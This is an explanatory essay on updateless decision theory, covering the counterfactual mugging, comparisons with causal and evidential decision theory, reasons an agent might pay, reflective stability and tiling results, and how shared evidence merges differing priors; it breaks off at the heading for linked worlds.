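# Updateless decision theory: whether evidence washes out the prior, what concern for other worlds costs, and whether such agents survive competition

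## What is an updateless agent, and what does it pay for?

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice under which an agent follows the plan that looked best before it had observed anything. Under most other theories, the agent first revises its beliefs based on what it has observed, then picks the action that looks best given the revised beliefs. The two procedures usually lead to the same action. They differ when someone can predict what the agent would do in situations that may never arise, and an updateless agent may then pay money for the sake of an outcome that it knows did not happen. Wei Dai first described the theory in 2009 on LessWrong, an online forum that has hosted much of the later argument about it.

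### Priors, posteriors and policies

Decision theorists usually represent uncertainty as a set of possible worlds, where a world is one complete way things could be, down to how each coin lands. An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it assigns to those worlds before any observation. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes Bayesian reasoning, the standard method, as starting from a large collection of possible environments and ruling out those that conflict with what the agent observes. The agent then scales up the probabilities of the remaining worlds until they sum to one, which gives its posterior. Suppose an urn holds five red and five white balls. Before any draw, the probability that the second ball will be red is 1/2. After the agent sees a red ball drawn first, the probability is 4/9, because four of the nine balls left are red.

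Utility is a number that measures how much the agent values the way a world turns out. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. To keep the sums below simple, each dollar counts as one unit of utility, so a 50% chance of winning $10 has an expected utility of 5.

A policy is a rule that fixes an action for every observation the agent might make. "Take the umbrella if the forecast is rain, and otherwise leave it at home" is a policy. With two possible forecasts and two possible actions, there are four policies. An updateless agent follows the policy with the highest expected utility according to its prior, whereas an updateful agent chooses each action to maximize expected utility according to its current posterior.

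### Causal and evidential decision theory

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent judges an action by what it would bring about. Joyce (2009) adds in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* that this holds even when taking the action is a sign of something bad that it does not cause.

An agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) judges an action by how good the news would be if it learned that it had taken that action. Good news counts in the action's favour even when it is about things the action cannot change.

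CDT and EDT recommend different actions in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy. In the version in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015), two identical agents each cooperate or defect without communicating. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. A CDT agent treats the copy's move as already settled. If the copy cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1, so the CDT agent defects whatever p is. An EDT agent takes its own cooperation as evidence that the copy is cooperating too, so it cooperates.

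Both theories, in their usual form, are updateful, meaning that the agent takes its observations as given before it compares actions. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) show this by writing out both calculations in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*.

### The counterfactual mugging

Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, devised the problem that most plainly shows what an agent can lose by being updateless. Omega, a perfectly reliable and honest predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 on tails. The coin has already landed tails when Omega explains these rules to the agent and asks for the money.

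Nesov rules out the easy reasons to pay. The agent had never heard of the arrangement before the toss, so it could not have signed a contract or otherwise bound itself. It will never meet Omega again, so it has no reputation to build. In a postscript, Nesov adds that the coin is deterministic and falls the same way in all but a negligible share of the branches of a quantum universe, so the agent can't justify paying by supposing that the coin landed heads in another branch.

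Before the toss, the policy of paying on tails is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950,

and the policy of refusing is worth nothing, since Omega neither takes nor gives anything. After the agent has seen tails, the probability of heads is zero. Paying is now worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0. The agent's tastes have not changed in the meantime, and the only thing it has learned is how the coin fell.

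The problem still arises if Omega is an imperfect predictor. Suppose it predicts correctly with probability q, whichever policy the agent has. Before the toss, the expected value of paying is $5,000q − $50 and that of refusing is $5,000(1 − q). Because the prize is so much larger than the payment, paying is better whenever q exceeds 0.505, only slightly above chance.

The LessWrong wiki article *Updateless Decision Theory* (2025) points out that agents that follow CDT or EDT refuse to pay Omega, although both would have seen the value of agreeing if asked early enough. How early depends on the theory. Suppose Omega makes its prediction by scanning the agent and running a simulation. A CDT agent will commit to paying if asked before the scan, because its commitment then causes the simulation to pay. Between the scan and the toss it will not, because it can no longer affect the simulation.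 An EDT agent will commit at any point until it learns the result of the toss, as long as it regards its own choice as evidence about the simulation's. (Either agent may also pay after the toss if it suspects that it is itself the simulation, which the usual account leaves out.) This pattern, in which an agent would commit in advance to a choice that it later declines to make, is called dynamic inconsistency.

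### The updateless rule

An updateless agent has no such conflict, because it makes its choice from the prior throughout. It follows the policy π that maximises

Σ_w P(w) × U(w, π),

where the sum runs over all worlds w, P(w) is the prior probability of w, and U(w, π) is the utility of how w turns out if the agent's policy is π. The second term covers every way in which the policy makes a difference to w, including through a predictor's forecast of it. In the mugging there are two worlds with probability 0.5 each. For the paying policy, U is 10,000 in the heads world and −100 in the tails world, and the sum is 4,950. For the refusing policy it is 0 in both. The agent therefore adopts the paying policy, sees tails, checks what that policy prescribes on tails, and pays. The posterior never enters the calculation.

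According to *Timeline of decision theory*, Nesov published his problem in March 2009, and Dai followed in August with a post that did not yet use the name UDT. Soares and Fallenstein point to similar ideas from the philosophers David Gauthier, who argued in 1994 for choosing among whole policies, and Christopher Meacham, who published a procedure similar to Dai's in 2010.

Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, models the agent as an algorithm S and each world as a program that may run S. The mugging becomes a short program with two branches. One branch runs S and subtracts $100 if S pays. The other runs Omega's prediction of S and adds $10,000 if Omega predicts that S would pay. (Dai has the sides of the coin the other way round.) When the agent chooses an output, it settles what happens wherever a program runs S or anything logically tied to S.

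The sum over worlds is a special case of Dai's scheme, which also allows preferences over whole combinations of worlds. It applies when the agent's preferences about one world do not depend on what happens in another. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) gives a more formal statement, using a function called the "mathematical intuition" that returns the probability that the worlds would run in a given way if the agent had a given policy. Nobody has a finished account of that function. Such an account must explain what would follow if a fixed algorithm produced an output that it does not produce, and Soares and Fallenstein wrote in 2015 that no fully satisfactory theory of such cases existed. The mugging can be analyzed without one, because the problem stipulates how Omega's prediction depends on the agent.

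In Dai's first version, now known as UDT 1.0, an agent that received an observation chose the single action with the highest expected utility according to the prior, rather than comparing policies. That is enough for the mugging, but it can leave an agent unable to coordinate with itself. The LessWrong article gives a simple example. Someone tosses a coin, shows the agent the result and offers a choice between $10 and $20. They also simulate what the agent would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, and they pay nothing if the two choices differ.

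The agent should take $20 whichever side of the coin it sees. But a UDT 1.0 agent chooses only its answer for the side it has seen and has to guess its answer for the other. *UDT1.01* (Diffractor, 2024) compares it to a player who acts as if independent of everyone else's decisions instead of teaming up with its alternate selves. Suppose its prior puts 80% on the other answer being $10. Then choosing $10 is worth 0.8 × $10 = $8 and choosing $20 is worth 0.2 × $20 = $4, so it takes the $10. If it reasons the same way on the other side of the coin, its pessimistic guess is correct, and nothing it experiences will show it the mistake.

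Dai's own counter-example, from February 2010, shows that UDT 1.0 can't be rescued by having the agent assume that its two answers always match. Two copies of an agent, numbered 1 and 2, each choose option A or option B, and each gets $10 only if their choices differ. If an agent assumes that the other copy will choose the same option, it expects $0 whether it picks A or B. If it assumes that the other copy will choose the opposite, A and B look equally good, and both copies may well choose A.

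Dai's fix, UDT 1.1, chooses the whole policy at once, as in the formula above. In the coin case there are four policies. Always taking $10 is worth $10, always taking $20 is worth $20, and the two mixed policies are worth nothing. In the copies case, the policy "A if I am number 1, B if I am number 2" wins $10 for each copy.

### What an updateless agent does with evidence

An updateless agent fixes its policy once, but a policy is a rule for responding to observations, so the agent can still respond to everything it sees. The word "updateless" is easily misread to mean that the agent ignores what it sees. One commenter under Nesov's post read the theory this way, objecting that an agent that never updates its policy must be relying on an old prior when it has a better posterior available. Another correctly replied that nothing in the theory stops the agent from doing different things in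 different circumstances.

In an example from Dai's post, an AI forecasts the colour of each ball drawn from the urn of five red and five white balls. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that appeared. The policy with the best average score is to give red a probability equal to the fraction of the remaining balls that are red. An updateless agent with this policy gives red a probability of 1/2 on the first draw, 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two, exactly as an agent that updates would.

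The two agree because no draw has any bearing on the agent's score in another. What it would have said after a white ball makes no difference to its score after a red one. When that is so, for an agent that makes one observation o and then acts, the sum over worlds breaks up by observation:

Σ_w P(w) × U(w, π) = Σ_o P(o) × [ Σ_w P(w | o) × U(w, π(o)) ].

P(w | o) is the posterior probability of w after the agent sees o, and π(o) is the action that the policy prescribes for o, so the bracketed term is the expected utility of that action under the posterior. Each observation has its own bracket and its own action, so the agent can maximise each bracket separately, which is the same as updating and then choosing.

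In the mugging the sum does not break up like this, because what the agent receives in the heads world depends on π(tails), the action it would take in the tails world. Two worlds are linked when the outcome in one depends on what the agent would do in the other. Only such links can make an updateless agent choose differently from an updateful one with the same prior and the same view of what its actions affect. In *Another attempt to explain UDT*, cousin_it (2010) argues for paying on the grounds that, by assumption, the one decision affects both the heads universe and the tails universe, and the two have equal weight.

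Worlds can be linked without a being like Omega. The LessWrong article gives the example of Alice, who threatens to retaliate if Bob steals from her, even though retaliating would cause her some loss. Once Bob has stolen something small, carrying out the threat only adds to her losses, so a CDT agent in her place would not retaliate. But whether Bob steals depends on what he expects her to do, and this links the world where he steals to the world where he doesn't. If people seldom steal from those who retaliate, a policy of retaliating can be worth the occasional loss.

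Soares and Fallenstein argue that choosing by policy can only help, because an agent that selects policies can always pick the one that imitates updating, while an agent that updates cannot always imitate the best policy. This is true if we score policies by the prior, but choosing by policy does not help an agent that has already seen tails and is about to lose $100.

### Who gains from the payment

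In the mugging, the agent gains in the heads world, but by the time Omega asks for money, the agent's evidence has ruled that world out. Counterfactual concern means giving weight to such a world in a decision. Paying the $100 benefits nothing that exists, except through whatever Omega may do with the money.

The prisoner's dilemma against a copy has a different beneficiary, the copy, which actually exists. It may be in a sealed room or a distant galaxy, beyond any causal influence, but it still receives its payoff. Whatever the copy does, cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and raises the copy's by 2. The agent recovers its loss only because the copy runs the same algorithm and so also cooperates, which leaves each with 2 instead of the 1 they would get from mutual defection.

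Both payments are acausal costs: the agent gives up resources for a benefit that comes through prediction or correlation, not as a causal effect of its action. But an agent can accept one and reject the other. MacDermott and colleagues show this by pairing the dilemma with a problem in which an agent sees two transparent boxes, one holding $1,000 and the other $1 million, and may take both or only the second. A predictor filled the second box only if it foresaw that the agent, on seeing the million, would leave the thousand behind. An ordinary EDT agent cooperates with its copy but takes both boxes, because the million is already in plain view. An updateless version of CDT leaves the thousand but defects against its copy. UDT combines the updateless choice of policy with the idea that the agent's decision settles the output of every instance of its algorithm, so a UDT agent can incur both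 kinds of cost.

How much this matters depends on three questions. The first is whether, and when, shared evidence leads updateless agents with different priors to make the same choices. Two of them can see the same coin land tails and still choose differently, because one started with a probability of 1/2 for heads and pays, while the other started with 1/200 and refuses. The second is why an agent would accept losses of either sort, and how large they can become. The third is whether an agent that keeps accepting these losses can compete with rivals that don't, or whether it must first gather enough power that the losses no longer threaten it.

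## Why pay for a world known not to be actual?

An agent that hands Omega $100 on tails knows that the $10,000 will never come. UDT's formula tells it to pay, but someone who follows the arithmetic may still wonder what the agent thinks it gets for its money. Writers on UDT have given several answers, all of which support paying in Nesov's standard problem. To tell them apart, we have to change the problem, for example by shrinking the prize, replacing the coin with a fact of arithmetic, or considering an agent that never had a chance to commit itself.

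### Probabilities as degrees of care

People usually treat a probability as a degree of belief, but it is hard to say what the belief is about. *Probabilities are not the right concept* points out that even a 10% chance of rain tomorrow does not refer to any tangible fact about the world. A prior is more puzzling still, because the agent holds it before seeing anything. Dai, in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009), considered four readings. On the first, only one possible world is real, and the prior expresses beliefs about which one it is. On the second, all possible worlds are real, and the prior expresses beliefs about which one the agent is in. On the third, worlds are real to different degrees, and the prior measures how real each one is. On the fourth, all possible worlds are real, and the prior measures how much the agent cares about each.

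Dai thought all four readings leave the weights arbitrary. An agent that has observed nothing knows nothing about how one world came to be the real one, or how reality came to be divided among several. Technical priors are arbitrary too. One well-known prior weights each world by the chance that a universal computer, fed random input, would produce it, but someone has to pick the computer, and different computers give different weights. Dai leaned towards the fourth reading because he thought arbitrary values are acceptable in a way that arbitrary beliefs are not. He admitted that this only adds another hard problem to those already grouped under "values".

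On this reading, the mugged agent cares equally about the heads world and the tails world. When it sees tails, it learns which world it is acting in, but this gives it no reason to care less about the other. It still values the policy of paying as highly as it did before the toss, so it pays.

A commenter on the post objected that if no fact settles which world is real, people might as well care only about worlds where everything goes their way. The reply was that people don't choose what they care about this way, just as they don't choose to assign infinite utility to everything. Suppose someone proved to you that all possible worlds are real. If you still wouldn't put all your money into lottery tickets, you already care more about simple, lawful worlds than about lucky ones.

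This is a good answer to the charge that anything goes, but it doesn't show that anyone must care about the heads world. A person who stops caring about that world after seeing tails has different values from the payer, but has made no mistake by this account's standard.

The account also doesn't explain why an agent should multiply its concern for each world by the utility there and add the results. A standard argument for maximizing expected utility is that someone whose choices are inconsistent can accept a series of trades that guarantees a loss. But an updateless agent makes only one choice, of a policy, so it has no other choice for that one to conflict with. A defender can answer that the agent's preferences among policies should still be consistent, whether or not it ever faces each comparison. That is reasonable, but it gives up the threat of a guaranteed loss, which was the persuasive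 part of the argument.

### Updating as a change in what one cares about

The usual description of an updateful agent that refuses to pay is that it has learned that the heads world isn't real. Under another description, called pseudo-Bayesian decision theory, the agent never rules out any world but becomes indifferent to worlds in which it does not exist as a conscious observer. An agent that refuses to pay must then also explain why it stopped caring about those worlds.

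Whether the agent pays depends largely on who counts as the same observer. The agent also exists in the heads world, where it sees the other side of the coin. If it is indifferent only to worlds that don't contain it, it still cares about the heads world and pays. It refuses only if it is indifferent to every world that lacks an observer who has seen exactly what it has seen.

Even the milder indifference has strange results when an agent's choices affect whether it exists. Suppose a founder will create an agent to run a famine-relief fund only if she predicts that it will keep a burdensome rule. If she doesn't create it, nobody will relieve the famine. Once created, the agent considers breaking the rule. If it gives no weight to worlds in which nobody created it, it ignores the famine in those worlds and breaks the rule. A founder who foresees this will not create the agent.

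An agent could also keep some of its concern. Let k be the weight that it gives the heads world after seeing tails, as a fraction of the weight it gave before. Paying is then worth

0.5 × k × prize − 0.5 × $100,

so the agent pays if k is greater than $100 divided by the prize. For a prize of $10,000, any k above 0.01 is enough. For a prize of $101, k must be above 0.99. A fully updateless agent pays in both cases, while an agent that has lost nine-tenths of its concern pays in the first and refuses in the second. The standard mugging is therefore a weak test of updatelessness. Someone who feels that they ought to pay may have only a little concern for the heads world, which the hundredfold prize makes decisive.

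In another middle position, the agent is updateless in its concern for other people but updates on the evidence in its concern for itself. Such an agent would refuse to pay Omega if it had wanted the $10,000 for a holiday, but might pay if it would have given the money to a hospital.

The reason for this division is that selfishness is hard to express in UDT. U(w, π) scores a whole world without marking which person in it is the agent. Suppose a machine is about to copy a woman into rooms A and B. Beforehand, she would accept a plan that takes $1 from the person in room A and gives $2 to the person in room B. Afterwards, the person in room A, if she is selfish, wishes she hadn't accepted it. She has learned nothing surprising, but "me" now refers to the person in room A.

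The agent would choose neither compromise in advance. Before the toss, an agent that expects to keep a tenth of its concern would rather keep all of it. With a prize of $101, for example, its later self will turn down a policy that it now values at 50 cents. This is the same conflict as in the full mugging, with less money at stake.

### Paying on principle

An agent might pay without caring about the heads world. It might care only about whether its own act in the actual world is right, where the right act is the one that maximizes a fixed function, which happens to be UDT's sum over worlds. The heads world appears in the calculation, but the agent doesn't have to believe it exists or care what happens in it. People sometimes act like this when they pay a lost bet that nobody could enforce. They pay because they owe the money, without thinking about how things would have gone had they won.

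This describes the agent's state of mind but does not explain why the function should have that form. The explanation has to come from the agent's builder. Someone who builds an agent before the toss and will collect its winnings has an ordinary reason to build one that pays, and the agent carries out that design.

The account oddly implies that if an agent wants only to act rightly, no mugger can take anything that matters to it. Even if Omega asks it to give up utility instead of dollars, the agent gains as much as it can by doing the right thing, whatever happens next. Critics objected that we could describe any agent this way, including one that always takes the first option it hears. They are right that the description gives no reason to favour UDT over other theories. It is more useful for explaining how a person might bring themselves to pay, since people already act from duty, honour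 and consistency.

### A beneficiary that exists

The payment would be easier to understand if somebody really received the $10,000. Nesov's stipulation about quantum branches rules out the simplest way for that to happen, so the recipient would have to exist in some larger reality, such as the one in Max Tegmark's Mathematical Universe Hypothesis. *What does probability really mean* (2022) mentions that this view has followers on LessWrong. If every possible world exists, somewhere an agent just like the payer sees heads and collects the money. Paying then helps a real stranger, much like cooperating with a distant copy.

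Some defenders of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics already treat probabilities as degrees of care about a person's own future branches. In the mugging, however, the heads branch split off before the agent had to decide, so the agent would have to care about people who share its past but not its future.

A harder case for this account replaces the coin with a digit of π. Omega picks a distant binary digit that the agent hasn't computed, asks for $100 if it is 1, and would have paid $10,000 if it were 0. The digit is 1. π has the same value in every possible world, so even if all possible worlds exist, nobody in any of them receives the $10,000. The payer could suppose that in some other world Omega made the same offer with 0 and 1 swapped, to an agent who reasons the same way. Someone would then benefit, but this adds an assumption about Omega's behaviour that isn't part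 of the problem.

Alternatively, if Omega predicts by running a detailed simulation, the agent may suspect that it is the simulation. Its choice would then determine whether the real agent gets $10,000. If the probability of this is s, paying has an expected value of $10,000s − $100(1 − s), which is positive whenever s exceeds about 0.0099. An ordinary updateful agent can reason this way without caring about any unreal world. But it must care about the real agent's money even if it is itself a simulation, and it must suppose that Omega told the simulation something false about the coin. The argument also fails if Omega predicts without running a conscious simulation.

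Only some of these reasons still support paying when the agent had no earlier chance to commit itself, or when the mugging depends on something it has always known.

| Reason for paying | Coin toss that the agent could have prepared for | Agent comes into existence after the toss | Digit of π that the agent has always known |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent committed itself earlier | Supports paying | No support | No support |
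| The agent cares about worlds that are not actual | Supports paying | Supports paying | Only if it cares about impossible worlds |
| The other world exists | Supports paying | Supports paying | Only if Omega makes the reverse offer somewhere |
| The agent may be a simulation | If Omega simulates | If Omega simulates | Only if a simulation could be wrong about the digit |

Some people instead come to UDT by elimination, because they find that CDT and EDT each go wrong in some problem, or because they distrust the reasoning about "which observer am I?" that updating sometimes requires. They may want to pay in all three cases, but in the last one they still have to explain why a digit that could not have been different deserves any weight. UDT does not settle this, because it takes the prior as given.

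### Would the agent choose to be a payer?

The most common argument for paying begins with the fact that even a CDT or EDT agent would commit itself to paying if asked early enough. It can make one blanket commitment to act as it would have committed to act had it known what was coming, which covers arrangements it hasn't heard of yet. LessWrong users call the resulting agent the "son of" the original theory, such as son-of-CDT. This agent is updateless only from the day it commits, and its prior is whatever it believed that day. If it already knew by then how a coin had landed, the commitment gives it no reason to pay in an arrangement that depends on that coin.

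Nesov's agent made no commitment, so the argument needs a stronger premise, that an agent should do what it would have committed to do. One defence of this premise is that the purpose of decision theory is to work out in advance how to act. Anyone thinking about the mugging now has not yet faced it, so heads and tails are both still possible, and the policy of paying is plainly better. It would be strange to reach this conclusion and then discard it when faced with the mugging.

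Critics accept all of this for future muggings, but they ask about somebody who meets Omega today without having thought about the matter before. Suppose Omega asks for her hand instead of $100, and would have saved her life if the coin had landed heads. She would have agreed to this in advance, but it's not obvious why she should give up a hand because of an agreement she never made.

Each side accuses the other of assuming what it has to prove, and both charges seem fair to me. The defender of paying says that payers do better on average. The critic answers that this average includes the heads world, and whether that world should count is what they disagree about. When the critic says that the heads world shouldn't count because it isn't actual, the defender answers that this already judges the choice from the posterior.

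Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, traces disputes of this kind to a choice of experiment. A pharmacist tests a drug by varying one thing and observing the effect, and a decision theorist can do the same in thought. In the problem with two transparent boxes, we can hold the prediction fixed and vary the act, in which case taking both boxes always gains an extra $1,000. Or we can vary the agent's decision theory, in which case agents whose theory tells them to leave the $1,000 end up with $1 million. Greene prefers the second experiment because he finds it odd that an agent's rationality would make it do worse, once differences in ability, belief and luck are set aside. He finds the same idea in earlier philosophers. Gauthier called a disposition rational only if the person who has it can expect to do at least as well as with any other. Meacham held that if the followers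 of one theory can expect to be richer, that is a prima facie reason to favour the theory.

The result in the mugging also depends on whether we vary the act or the theory. If we vary the act after tails, paying loses $100. If we vary the theory over 1,000 muggings, the payers collect about $4.95 million in total and the refusers get nothing. However, the agent that leaves the thousand behind can see its million in the other box, whereas the payer facing Omega on tails is $100 poorer than a refuser in the same position. Greene's experiment favours the payer only if we count the agents who saw heads.

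A variant called the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma avoids this difficulty. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent that always pays gains $9,900 on heads and on tails alike. An agent that treats the prize as already settled refuses either way and gets nothing, so it does worse in the actual world, which is the only one it cares about. This is a real objection to some updateful agents, but it doesn't show that anyone should pay in Nesov's problem. An EDT agent that takes its payment on heads as evidence that it would have paid on tails will pay in the variant but still refuse in Nesov's problem, where no prize can follow tails.

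### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

Philosophers have long studied people whose plans conflict with their later choices. The LessWrong article *Updateless Decision Theory* gives an example. Someone may find $100 in one week as good as $200 in two weeks, but much prefer $200 in a year and a week to $100 in a year. As the year passes, the $100 becomes more tempting.

A naive chooser plans to wait for the $200 and then takes the $100. A sophisticated chooser foresees this, so she reasons backwards from her last choice to her first and makes only plans she expects to carry out. If she wants the $200, she looks for a way to put the $100 out of reach. A resolute chooser plans to wait and then does so because that was the plan. McClennen defended resolute choice in 1990, and Gauthier and Lara Buchak have also written about it. Accounts differ over whether resolve is an inner power to bind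 oneself or a way of letting the earlier plan count in the later decision.

Suppose a naive, a resolute and a sophisticated chooser each hear about the mugging before the coin toss. The naive chooser plans to pay on tails but then refuses. The resolute chooser makes the same plan and follows it. An updateless agent also pays, even if it never made a plan. The sophisticated chooser knows that she will refuse on tails, so she never plans to pay. She is dynamically consistent because she acts as she planned, and she keeps her $100.

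The LessWrong article presents UDT as a cure for dynamic inconsistency, but sophisticated choice cures it too, so defenders of UDT need a different objection to sophisticated choice. They can object that the sophisticated chooser seems to lack reflective stability, because she would rather be a different kind of chooser. Before the toss, she would pay any price below $4,950 for a pill that would make her pay on tails.

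Richard Pettigrew calls a decision theory self-recommending if someone who uses it to choose among decision theories finds it among the permissible ones. Brian Skyrms and Meacham discussed similar tests before him. It is not clear that sophisticated choice fails this test. If taking the pill is one more act within the problem, a sophisticated chooser should buy it, and she has followed her theory throughout. But if taking the pill means adopting a new theory, she has used her old theory to reject that same theory.

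Even if she fails the test, we still need a reason to think that matters. People lock their phones in drawers before they start work, and few would call them irrational for needing the drawer. Insisting that a good theory never leaves an agent wanting such a device comes close to assuming that resolute choice is correct. But when the pill isn't available, the sophisticated chooser has to forgo the gain that a resolute one can expect.

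### Is UDT reflectively stable?

If reflective stability is the test, UDT should pass it. Suppose that results depend only on the policy the agent ends up carrying out. Any change the agent could make to itself leads to some policy, but it could follow that policy without changing, and would do so if the policy had the highest expected utility according to the prior. A change can therefore match what the agent would have done anyway, but can't improve on it.

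For years this remained a conjecture. The doubtful step is the assumption that only the policy matters. Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* describes a case where the timing of the agent's decision also matters. Alice and Bob each send a successor to play a game in which a player can pay $1 to send the other player $10. Each successor can be either a machine that never pays or an updateless EDT agent that picks whichever action has the higher expected utility according to its sender's prior. Nobody observes or predicts anyone else's choice.

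Alice thinks that Bob is equally likely to send either kind of successor, and that two updateless successors would almost certainly act alike. If her updateless successor pays, Bob's successor will also pay if it is updateless, so paying is worth −$1 + 0.5 × $10 = $4. If her successor doesn't pay, Bob's almost certainly won't either, and the result is about $0. The updateless successor would therefore pay.

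Alice herself follows EDT, and she does not regard her choice of successor as evidence about what Bob or his successor will do. Whatever Bob's successor sends, she is $1 better off if hers keeps its money, so she chooses the machine that never pays. If Bob reasons the same way, both get nothing, although two updateless successors would have earned $9 each.

Alice's choice and her successor's choice correlate with different things. Finnveden concludes that an EDT agent would want its successor to benefit those whose choices correlate with the agent's own when it picks the successor, and not to act on new correlations. It would therefore not turn itself into an updateless EDT agent. But if Alice and Bob could each see what the other had sent, an updateless successor would be a much better choice.

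A similar argument may apply to an agent that is already updateless. Its prior can connect its later decision to facts that have no connection with its earlier one. By that same prior, paying is then worthwhile given the later decision to pay, but wasteful given an earlier act that would force the same payment. This gives the earlier self a reason to change what the later self will do.

The natural reply is that every stability theorem rests on assumptions, so we should ask when UDT is stable. Stability here requires that a decision have the same correlations as an earlier self-modification that would enforce it, so that the world may respond to the agent's policy but not to how or when the agent settled on it. This would exclude the counterexample, but it is a strong assumption. A person might program an AI to take some action, or the AI might decide for itself a thousand years later, when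 it is vastly more capable. The person's choice probably correlates with the choices of other people, and the AI's with those of other advanced AIs. A defender can still say that an agent which replaces itself sensibly in such a case has done nothing wrong, but that gives up the claim that UDT is stable there.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches basic theorems about "tiling" for several versions of UDT. An agent tiles if it keeps its properties over time. Earlier work studied agents that had to prove that their actions met some standard. Löb's theorem was an obstacle, because it limits how far a formal system can prove that its own proofs are reliable. Stuart Armstrong had noticed that agents who reason with probabilities avoid this obstacle, but he had not proved that they tile.

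*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* restates one of the 2025 results, which concerns UDT 1.0, the version that chooses single actions. Such an agent never strictly prefers an action that modifies it to the best action that doesn't, though it may be indifferent between them. If the argument from shifting correlations is sound, the theorem's assumptions must exclude the cases where that argument applies.

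*Tiling Without Omniscience* tries to work with weaker assumptions. It keeps the independence of branch probabilities as an axiom, but lets an agent drop it if the agent accepts bounded optimality and a condition it can check. An agent that insists on the best result overall has to explore its environment instead. *Coherent care* mentions plans for another tiling theorem and the difficulty of narrowing them down to an achievable next step. A stronger theorem would reassure an agent that is already updateless, but an updateful agent that has just seen tails could accept the proof and still refuse to pay the $100.

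## When does evidence wash out an updateless agent's prior?

People who start with different beliefs and see the same evidence usually end up with similar beliefs. Mathematicians have proved this, under fairly mild conditions, for agents that update. An updateless agent never replaces its prior, so the theorems don't apply directly to its choices. We can still use them by asking which parts of the prior affect what the agent does.

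### Agents that update

Suppose one agent gives a hypothesis a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1. They both see the same ten observations, each twice as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. Each observation doubles an agent's odds on the hypothesis, so all ten multiply the odds by 1,024. The first agent's odds rise from 9:1 to 9,216:1, a probability of about 0.9999. The second agent's odds rise from 1:9 to about 114:1, a probability of about 0.991.

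The agents' odds still differ by a factor of 81, as they did at the start. But the gap between their probabilities has shrunk from 0.8 to less than 0.01, so they now agree on most choices. Suppose each can pay $1 for insurance that pays out $1,000 if the hypothesis is false. After ten observations, only the second agent buys it. After fourteen of the same kind, neither does.

Evidence can also temporarily increase the disagreement between two agents. If they assign a hypothesis probabilities of 0.5 and 0.01, and both make an observation that is ten times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, their probabilities rise to about 0.91 and 0.09.

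David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the best-known general result in 1962. *Understanding the merging of opinions* explains it with two people, Ann and Bob, who watch an endless series of coin tosses. Each has a prior over all infinite sequences of tosses and predicts the rest by updating on the tosses so far. The theorem concerns the total variation distance between their predictions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event (*Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, 2022).

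The theorem requires that Bob give zero probability to every event to which Ann gives zero. As QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains, the distance between their predictions then shrinks to zero with probability one under Bob's prior. If the condition also holds with the names swapped, the same is true under Ann's prior. Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, describe the two-way condition as agreement about which events are possible. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that the condition is essentially necessary as well as sufficient.

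Two agents' predictions may never converge, even if neither rules out any finite run of observations. Suppose Ann is certain that a coin is fair, and Bob is certain that each toss has a 60% chance of heads. Ann gives zero probability to a long-run frequency of 60%, and Bob gives zero to one of 50%, so however many tosses they see, Ann will give heads a probability of 0.5 on the next toss and Bob will give it 0.6. If each had given the other's hypothesis a probability of even 1%, several hundred tosses would normally have brought their predictions close together.

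Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir proved a related result in 1982 about reaching the truth. They assumed that the evidence would eventually distinguish any two possible worlds. Under that assumption, an agent's probability for any hypothesis expressible in a suitable formal language tends to 1 if the hypothesis is true and to 0 if it is false, except in a set of worlds to which the prior gives zero probability. *Essays on Learning and Induction* describes both kinds of result in terms of what Bayesian agents are *certain* will happen. This description is fair because "probability one" means probability one by the agent's own prior. The theorems also give no limit on how long convergence takes.

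If two updateful agents have the same utilities, their choices merge along with their beliefs. If utilities run from 0 to 1, an action's expected utilities under their two posteriors differ by at most the total variation distance between the posteriors. Once that distance is less than half the gap in expected utility between the best action and the second best, both agents choose the same action.

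### Step 1: worlds without links

When no worlds are linked, UDT's sum over worlds splits by observation, and the term for an observation o is P(o) times an expected utility under the posterior. Two updateless agents with different priors may disagree forever about P(o), the probability of seeing what they saw. This doesn't affect their choices, because P(o) multiplies the value of every action after o by the same amount. The best action depends on the prior only through the posterior, and the convergence theorems apply to the posterior.

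Take the agents that started at 0.9 and 0.1 and offer them a bet that wins $1 if the hypothesis is true and loses $5 if it is false. With no evidence, the first agent would accept and the second would refuse. Now let q be the probability of the ten observations if the hypothesis is false, so that their probability is 1,024q if it is true. For the agent that started at 0.1, the policy of betting after these observations is worth

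0.1 × 1,024q × $1 − 0.9 × q × $5 = $97.90q.

For the agent that started at 0.9, it is worth $921.10q. Both values are positive, so both agents bet, although neither has updated. Each agent's prior already gave more weight to worlds where the hypothesis is true and the ten observations occur than to worlds where it is false and they occur.

Dai gave a general form of this point in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. When an agent receives an input, some of the programs it cares about may neither give it that input nor depend on how it would respond to it. The agent can leave those programs out of its calculation, because they add the same amount to the value of every option and so don't affect which is best. It need not set their probabilities to zero and scale up the rest.

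### Step 2: linked worlds

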